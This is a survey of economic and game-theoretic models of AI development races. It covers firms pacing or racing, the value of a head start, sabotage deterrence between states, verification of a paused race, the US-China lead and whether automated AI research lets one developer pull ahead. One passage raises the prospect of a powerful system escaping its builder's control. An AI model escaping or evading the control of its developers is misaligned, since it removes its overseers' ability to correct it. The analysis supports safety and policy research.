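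A pacing equilibrium does not guarantee safety from every starting point, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. On the same numbers, with a 15 per cent discount rate and a constant hazard of 10 per cent above the threshold, two equally advanced firms will pause if safety research needs less than about 3.2 years to catch up with them. If it needs longer, they race, because the lost growth and the danger during the wait outweigh the safety at the end. Firms that would have paced if they had started in time may therefore refuse to stop once their lead over safety research equals about 1.6 years of racing.

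The firms can also cooperate in a way that is bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under some conditions, which these numbers meet, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn because it expects its own later. An agreement designed by two companies may therefore not be the one that a government concerned about the danger would want.

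### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

The threshold model shows when restraint is possible but does not measure how much faster rivals go than they would if they cooperated. The economist Li Gan quantifies this difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

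Running a system adds danger every month, even if its ability stays the same, and training a stronger one adds danger with each gain in ability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A slower laboratory has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of ability but spends longer at that level, so delay is worthwhile only if the added knowledge reduces danger by more than the extra time increases it.

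In one model, racing laboratories put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, so that they finished in 69 months with about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Capability research would almost stop, and most of the progress would come from growth in computing power. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

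Two forces make a racing laboratory less willing to delay than laboratories deciding together. Others bear part of the hazard that its speed adds, and it is competing for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan measures each force by the fall in cumulative hazard that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Laboratories deciding together would accept the month for a fall of 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A laboratory deciding alone bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing laboratory requires a fall of 8.25 per cent, 33 times what laboratories would accept together.

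Removing one force at a time gives these results:

| | Capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the contest is removed first, and 39 per cent if the hazard externality is removed first, for an average of 65 per cent. The order matters because their effects multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls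 to 44 per cent and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

One laboratory's restraint does little to reduce the danger in this model. If it alone cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, one team's commitment to complete safety could remove most of the danger, because only the winner's system could cause a disaster. In this model every laboratory adds to the hazard, so two fast laboratories remain dangerous whatever the third does.

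Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than it first appears to. If every laboratory must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, racing laboratories raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas it would fall to 4.1 per cent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on research. Gan therefore argues that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, would leave the race as fast as before. This conclusion holds only if an auditor's findings would never lead anyone to stop a project.

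### Where the calibration comes from and where it breaks

The three companies and the inputs of 18 months and 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation from August 2026. So does a third input, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are the group's judgments in a worked example. Gan's racing result therefore repeats two of the inputs, while the 69 months and 6 per cent are results that depend on the inputs.

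The strength of the contest is also inferred from an assumption rather than measured. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the value of a head start at whatever makes that choice an equilibrium. The contest explains so much because everything that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain is attributed to it. If laboratories race for other reasons, such as national rivalry or a founder's ambition, the effect of those reasons would still be counted as an effect of the commercial prize.

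For some inputs, no value of a head start makes 50 per cent a stable choice. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the danger is then concentrated in so few months that a laboratory can avoid much of its exposure by speeding up. If the value of a head start stays at its original level, the laboratories race even faster, at the 95 per cent maximum. This case is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months.

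The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality then push laboratories past 50 per cent without any contest. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the answers might be higher, but many researchers may still put the risk low enough that the split between contest and externality has no meaning.

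Despite these problems, the direction of the result holds. Rivals that take only part of the danger into account, and that gain from being early, go faster than they would under a rule that bound them all. The estimate of how much faster depends on a series of assumptions, including that each laboratory keeps one speed for the whole period and never responds to its rivals.

### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

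In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes attractive to firms once the hazard of a shared catastrophe is high enough. But in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy. Suppose a system of value *V* costs 1 to deploy and has an even chance of working as intended. If it works, the player that deployed it gets all of *V*, and if it fails, every player loses *D*. With *D* = 10, deploying first is worth ½*V* − 5 − 1, and letting the rival deploy is worth −5. The expected loss of 5 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice.

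The expected loss of 5 appears on both sides and cancels, so each player would rather deploy than follow once *V* is above 2. But deploying has a positive expected value only once *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss because following would be worse. If *D* rises to 100, the lower limit stays at 2 and the upper limit rises to 102, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making players more careful. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can avoid the war by holding back its first strike.

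A developer's belief that its own system is safer makes matters worse. If it thinks its system has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 50, it will think that deploying first lowers everyone's risk. With *D* = 10, this apparent benefit covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if the system had no commercial value. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, and a greater fear of catastrophe then makes each want to deploy sooner.

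The cancellation depends on comparing two cases in which somebody deploys. If *V* is 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, while both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan's formula for safety also makes a system more likely to work the longer developers study it, but his comparison holds the date fixed, which leaves out what both would gain by waiting. He defends this by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to deploy. But in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a different expectation about the rival would be equally stable. Tan's result is best read as an account of how hard it is to leave a racing equilibrium by warning people about the danger. In his view, even a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race.

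Sharing the prize would help, but the follower would need a large share. With *D* = 10, the suicide region closes only when the follower receives about 45 per cent of the value. As *D* grows, the share needed approaches half.

Rivalry can also make firms too slow to deploy. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that choose between deploying now and running private tests first. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and because the firms use similar methods, a rival also learns a good deal about its own system. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to take the risk. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms move from deploying too early to deploying less than would maximise their joint profit, and then to holding back as they would if they cooperated. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before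 it does further harm. Waiting for a rival to deploy is much less attractive if the first failure could be a catastrophe from which no one recovers.

### When it helps to know what rivals are doing

In the one-shot models, knowing that a rival was close often raised the risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder for firms. The two results concern different uses of information. A team that chooses once can use news of a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up to win. A firm that can change its speed can also respond to the news by doing so, and because its rival expects this response, the rival has less to gain from speeding up.

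To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for the length of the lag and gain a lasting lead before its rival reacts. With the earlier values and an effective hazard of 6 per cent, pacing can last only if the lag is about a year or less. At 10 per cent it can last with a lag of nearly six years, because a firm that breaks the arrangement faces more danger. Below 5 per cent pacing cannot last even without a lag, and above 15 per cent it can last with any lag.

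The same two economists reach a similar result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can't start again. A firm that learns its rival has stopped does best to stop at once, since the added danger of continuing outweighs the added profit. But the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. If firms learn of a rival's stop at or below a certain speed, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and ruin is certain. Above that speed, no equilibrium ends in certain ruin.

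The Han model gives a similar result for developers that copy their rivals. In a long race with little inspection, developers that respond to unsafe play by also playing unsafe help keep others playing safe, because a developer that cheats gains an advantage for only one round before its rival responds. In a short race, copying makes no difference to when safe play spreads, because the faster developer wins the large prize and later rounds can't make up for losing it.

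The kind of information developers disclose therefore matters as much as whether they disclose any. If companies quickly report how fast they are developing AI and how much computing power they use, rivals can respond when one of them breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that assesses frontier AI systems, inside companies to follow their unreleased models. If a ranking of who is closest to human-level AI were published when nobody could respond to it, close rivals would mainly learn that they could win the race by cutting a few tests. Prompt monitoring alone does not ensure restraint, however, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model however long or short the monitoring delay. Firms that can see each other perfectly may still race if each expects the other to.

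In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so there is no race to win. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's systems, so the laboratory bears the same share of the danger its research causes as it gets of the time saved. The laboratories therefore slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. This works only if publication is complete and immediate, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and private research brings back the reason to race. Publication also gives the findings to foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out.

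The threat of retaliation deters a developer only if retaliation can still harm it after it breaks an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits indefinitely, and a firm that gets ahead can always be punished by its rival. If human-level AI brought a decisive lead, a developer that broke an agreement shortly before reaching it might win before anyone could respond. Monitoring that supports restraint in the early years would then no longer support it near that point, unless rivals could detect the breach and respond within the few months that remained.

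## Theories of rivalry between states over advanced AI

If one company breaks an agreement to slow AI development, the other can sue it or ask a government to step in. Governments have no court or police force above them, so each must judge for itself whether the other is keeping its word and what to do if it isn't. States, unlike companies, can also use intelligence services to steal a rival's research and armed forces to attack a rival that seems close to a decisive lead.

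Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways an AI race could lead to war. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can't easily measure its AI, so both sides may expect to win a conflict. AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers might also remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could preserve that ability even against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

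Some theories describe rivalry over advanced AI as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and provoke a response. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that American AI development could raise the risk of a preventive attack even if it could never shift the balance of power, because adversaries act on the threat they perceive. It suggests that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This is difficult because adversaries would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise even after it became strong enough to break it.

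### Leaders, laggards and half-understood technology

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, a state that learns more about a technology can make it safer as well as more powerful, so a state that is behind has less reason to take risks as it catches up.

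Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. It then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning the race but also the highest risk of disaster, while a version one level below its limit is weaker but safer. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. A disaster costs both states 1.

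In an invented example, the laggard is at level 1 and the leader at level 2. The laggard's best version has a 20 per cent chance of winning, 10 per cent of disaster and 70 per cent of failing harmlessly. The laggard expects to lose if it waits. If enmity is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and one attempt is worth −0.1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = −0.52, so the laggard deploys. If enmity is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and one attempt −0.24, so it waits.

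If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. Suppose this version has a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster and the same 70 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. If both states keep deploying versions of this strength until the race ends, the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent while the laggard is behind and 3 per cent once it has caught up. A leader may also take more risks when the laggard is reckless, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

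A laggard is therefore dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have a chance of winning. It holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to win, and the danger rises when it catches up and begins to deploy. Third countries could in principle make a race safer by helping a dangerous laggard catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the danger.

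In this model, safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait while one is ahead, and use a safer version if they draw level. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall danger. A much larger advance would reduce it, as would a small one between bitter enemies who were going to deploy anyway.

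### Deterrence by sabotage

States in that model can deploy or wait, but they can't interfere with each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would face domination if the rival kept control of the system and catastrophe if it didn't, so it would have good reason to sabotage the project. If every power expected this response, none would gain by bidding for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert tampering through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

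MAIM requires more of a state than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack if enough of its weapons survive. A state that relies on sabotage must stop its rival's project before it succeeds, so it has to see the danger in time, be able to reach the project, know when to act and avoid starting a war.

Critics doubt that states would see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers could recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. A defender of MAIM can answer that a state needs only a rough warning, and that large data centres are hard to hide. But a data centre's size shows only how much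 computing power a rival has, and a new training method could bring superintelligence closer with no visible change.

Sabotage must also be able to stop a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably deny a rival progress. If it could not, the threat would be less credible. Repeated delays might be enough if they gave governments time to negotiate, but the victim would learn from each attack how to protect its facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

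Each side must know what would provoke an attack, but MIRI argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Some vagueness can help deterrence by keeping a rival well away from the line, but it can also lead a nervous government to attack a project that its owner considers ordinary commercial research.

The last condition is that sabotage stays limited. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the steps of escalation in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. MIRI replies that the stakes are so large and uncertain that governments' calculations would be volatile. A state that expected to lose everything might escalate beyond the agreed step.

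*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful task is to make their threats more stable. Among the critics, MIRI accepts that states won't stay passive, and Wildeford rejects the deterrence proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The reply gives a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect the threat of sabotage to prevent a race, because states may threaten each other and race anyway.

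### Racing for dominance and keeping a lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing (a decisive military advantage and the need to survive) are also reasons to avoid a race, because the rival has them too. A rival that expects to lose may see war as its last chance to survive, and the more decisive the advantage, the stronger its reason to fight before the leader finishes.

They add two dangers that remain even if the leading state avoids war. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power might escape the control of the state that built it, and a racing state has little time to check whether it will. If the state keeps control, the people who command the system could gain enough power to undermine liberal democracy at home. Winning the race could therefore destroy the independence and institutions that the state was trying to protect.

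The argument against racing is strongest against people who expect the winner to gain total dominance. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would preserve nuclear deterrence, a losing state has less reason to attack, but the winner also gains less. An advocate of racing could accept the premises and still reject the conclusion if they expected a win too sudden or secret for the rival to prevent and thought the risk of losing control was low.

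A more modest case for a national lead doesn't depend on dominating anyone. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes sceptics who argue that the United States has no choice but to race because it couldn't check whether China was slowing down. A country that is well ahead can also pause for safety work without losing its position. However, a rival can't easily tell a lead kept for this purpose from preparation for dominance, so even a cautious leader may provoke the response it fears.

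### What inspectors would have to check

The sceptics' argument is much weaker if countries can verify each other's restraint. An agreement would have to cover AI chips, large training runs and research, because progress in one can make up for limits on another.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale AI development needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Governments can also restrict access to chips and measure their computing power. Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario, describes how inspection might work during a pause agreed by the United States and China. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres.

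Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, since the same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run AI systems that do research. Plan A would therefore allow training only in audited clusters. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared clusters and check the work inside the ones they know about. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to check three kinds of restriction. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) tests several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

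Automated research is probably the hardest activity to check. An improvement in software may come from many small experiments, none large enough to stand out. AI workers looking for a better training method may also use chips much as AI workers serving customers do. Inspectors could examine records of the work, but those records contain the trade and military secrets that a country most wants to protect. The sceptics quoted by AI Frontiers expect countries to refuse inspections that would leak such secrets.

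### How long a verified pause could last

Even good inspection helps only if a country can respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it that agree to stop capability research while continuing safety work. The follower normally advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader.

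If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs more than six months to catch up. With constant speeds, catch-up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments, which implies that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

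The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips and a later programme would run faster. Closing the same gap would take 12 months for a programme launched at the start of the pause, but less than six months for one launched two years later.

Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, but if the other discovers the advance in time and restarts, both get 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains when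 both pause instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, voluntary cooperation can last until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 32, but if monitoring costs twice as much, it can't begin. Verified safety research that matches the leader's extends cooperation from month 19 to between months 25 and 26, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. Limits on new chips should also help, since cooperation ends because computing power grows. Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than any of these.

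Rivals have less time to respond when they are closer in computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Export controls that keep a rival short of chips could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, though they may also make the rival less willing to sign one.

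Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates show how the mechanism works and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still finishes the race after the leader, which restarts when the 36-month pause expires. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing firms.

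Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance in the underlying scenario is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat credible, and at the original monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only between about months 6 and 10.

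### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

Without an agreement, a country that slows down may fear that its rival will overtake it. Whether the rival would do so depends on how much of its progress comes from following the leader. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an estimate that China was 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. The article calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation (training one model on another's outputs), copying proven methods, buying training material after its price has fallen, and theft.

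The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that found an average lag of about seven months. The second builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, enough to produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about half of that lead.

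The estimate of how much time drafting saves China is uncertain. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, and ChinaTalk would add two months to the American lead for this reason. If the true gap is about nine months and the computing advantage is worth 13 months, drafting saves China only about four months instead of six or seven. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and developers have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, although companies that copy the models can still learn from the models' code and actions.

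ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. If companies held new models back for another six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and each doubling counts equally, giving up half the computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. A lasting limit would reduce it further, because China could keep adding chips.

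In Gan's model, the United States could also slow down a great deal and stay ahead. The leader can cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from half to just under 1 per cent without being overtaken. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's progress instead of 81, the leader would have less room to slow down, because the follower would catch a paused leader in 7.6 months instead of 12.

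Keeping the lead doesn't make the world much safer if the follower keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, when the leader cuts research to the lowest level that preserves its lead, the chance of a global catastrophe falls only from 80 to 72 per cent, because most of the danger then comes from the follower. A 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers it to 29 per cent if the leader's eventual success ends the danger from the follower's systems. If those systems remain dangerous until the follower finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent. The danger from a rival that doesn't slow down may therefore be a stronger objection to slowing down unilaterally than the fear of losing the lead.

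### How much of the race is rhetoric

These arguments assume that China would race if it could. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many American leaders speak as if it were. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. Companies have a commercial reason to support the view that China is racing, since it helps justify lighter regulation at home and restrictions on competitors abroad.

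If the countries are in a stag hunt, American talk of dominance could persuade China to start a race that it had not planned. China may be holding back now partly because it is short of chips. Chinese companies already compete hard to match American models, and their government could decide later to aim for superintelligence. American officials can learn more about whether it has done so from China's spending, chip purchases and research programmes than from American speeches about the race.

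## Whether automated AI research leaves one leader or many

The development race could end with one developer so far ahead that it could set up a singleton, or with several developers reaching human-level AI within months of each other and competing in a multipolar world. The gaps between the leading developers are small now, so the outcome depends on whether they widen once AI systems do most AI research.

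### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's capability. The same lead is therefore worth more when progress is faster:

| Capability doubles every | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
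| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these ratios need care. Researchers can estimate algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it grows between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. On those figures, a developer whose methods are four months behind the leader's needs 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computing power to train an equally capable system. If automated research made the slower trend run ten times as fast, that developer would need about 39 times as much. The leader's army would not be 39 times as strong, because weapons and factories take time to build.

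The table assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind. This is true if the two developers have equal resources, learn nothing from each other, and progress at a rate that depends only on their own capability. The follower then reaches each level of capability four months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. During steady exponential growth, the ratio of their capabilities is constant, but if the growth rate rises, the ratio does too. In an extreme case, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a theoretical point when it would become infinite. A leader 12 months from that point is 1.3 times as capable as a rival four months behind it. At four months from that point, the leader is 2 times as capable, and at one month, 5 times.

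Unequal resources or copying can change how far a follower lags behind the leader. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to complete a stretch of automated research. A follower that starts four months later and works at 80 per cent of the leader's speed, because it has fewer chips, needs 15 months and finishes seven months behind. If copying lets it work at 125 per cent of the leader's speed, it finishes less than two months behind.

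### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could have either result, and the 9 to 18 months on which Gan's calibration is based fall in that range.

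Six years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the same issue on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. A single project might then go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful too quickly for others to respond. He expected a few deep insights to matter most, so he thought even a small team could get far ahead.

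Hanson thought that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single project could produce alone. He expected AI developers to buy, sell and copy improvements as other firms do, and the whole world economy to grow faster. He pointed out that farming and industry had both raised growth enormously, but the first farmers and manufacturers had not taken over the world.

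Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of its progress one developer can produce without help. The present industry looks more like Hanson's picture, since building a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and several companies have models of similar ability. But Yudkowsky's argument is about a stage when AI does most of the research, and almost all the evidence so far comes from before that stage.

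### What widens a lead and what closes it

A lead can grow most directly if the best AI system does the best AI research. A better model can also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this revenue loop is already operating within individual AI firms.

Computing power may limit what automated researchers can do with their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If automated researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, a developer with twice the chips has an advantage that a rival can't easily overcome with better software. Some new methods also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C*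 is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

Secrecy protects a lead by giving rivals less to copy. It also lets a developer use its best system for research before anyone outside knows what it can do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

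However, a follower can learn from a leader's published work, products and former employees. Knowing which methods worked is valuable because so much research fails. When METR studied a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, The Decoder reported. A researcher who changes jobs can spare the new employer many of those failures. Followers may learn less this way if AI systems do the research and few people know the details.

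A rival that steals the leader's model matches that model at once but can fall behind again. If the leader's capability then doubles every month and the rival makes no progress of its own, the rival is a factor of 4 behind after two months. The rival also needs enough chips to run the model on the same scale as the leader. A rival can instead copy a released model by training on its outputs, but if this takes three months, the rival falls further behind in that time when progress is fast, unless AI speeds up the copying as well.

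Developers also share suppliers. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A trailing developer with enough money can buy some of that computing power, so the leader keeps an advantage in chips only if it can outbid its rivals or a government restricts sales to them.

Diminishing returns help followers because the leader has to make the difficult discoveries first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging ones. METR's test fits this comparison. People had made training the small model 33 times as fast through 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and they added little.

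### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Economists usually find that ideas become harder to discover as a field advances, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. In AI research, however, better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if developers added no human researchers or training compute.

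Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. The second is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They put this at 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. The third is the gain in research productivity from one more index point, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

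In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent a point. A self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 per cent a point, or roughly a ninefold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

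That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and a gain of 9 per cent exceeds it. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4 per cent a point. Research effort has also probably more than tripled recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026) on an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

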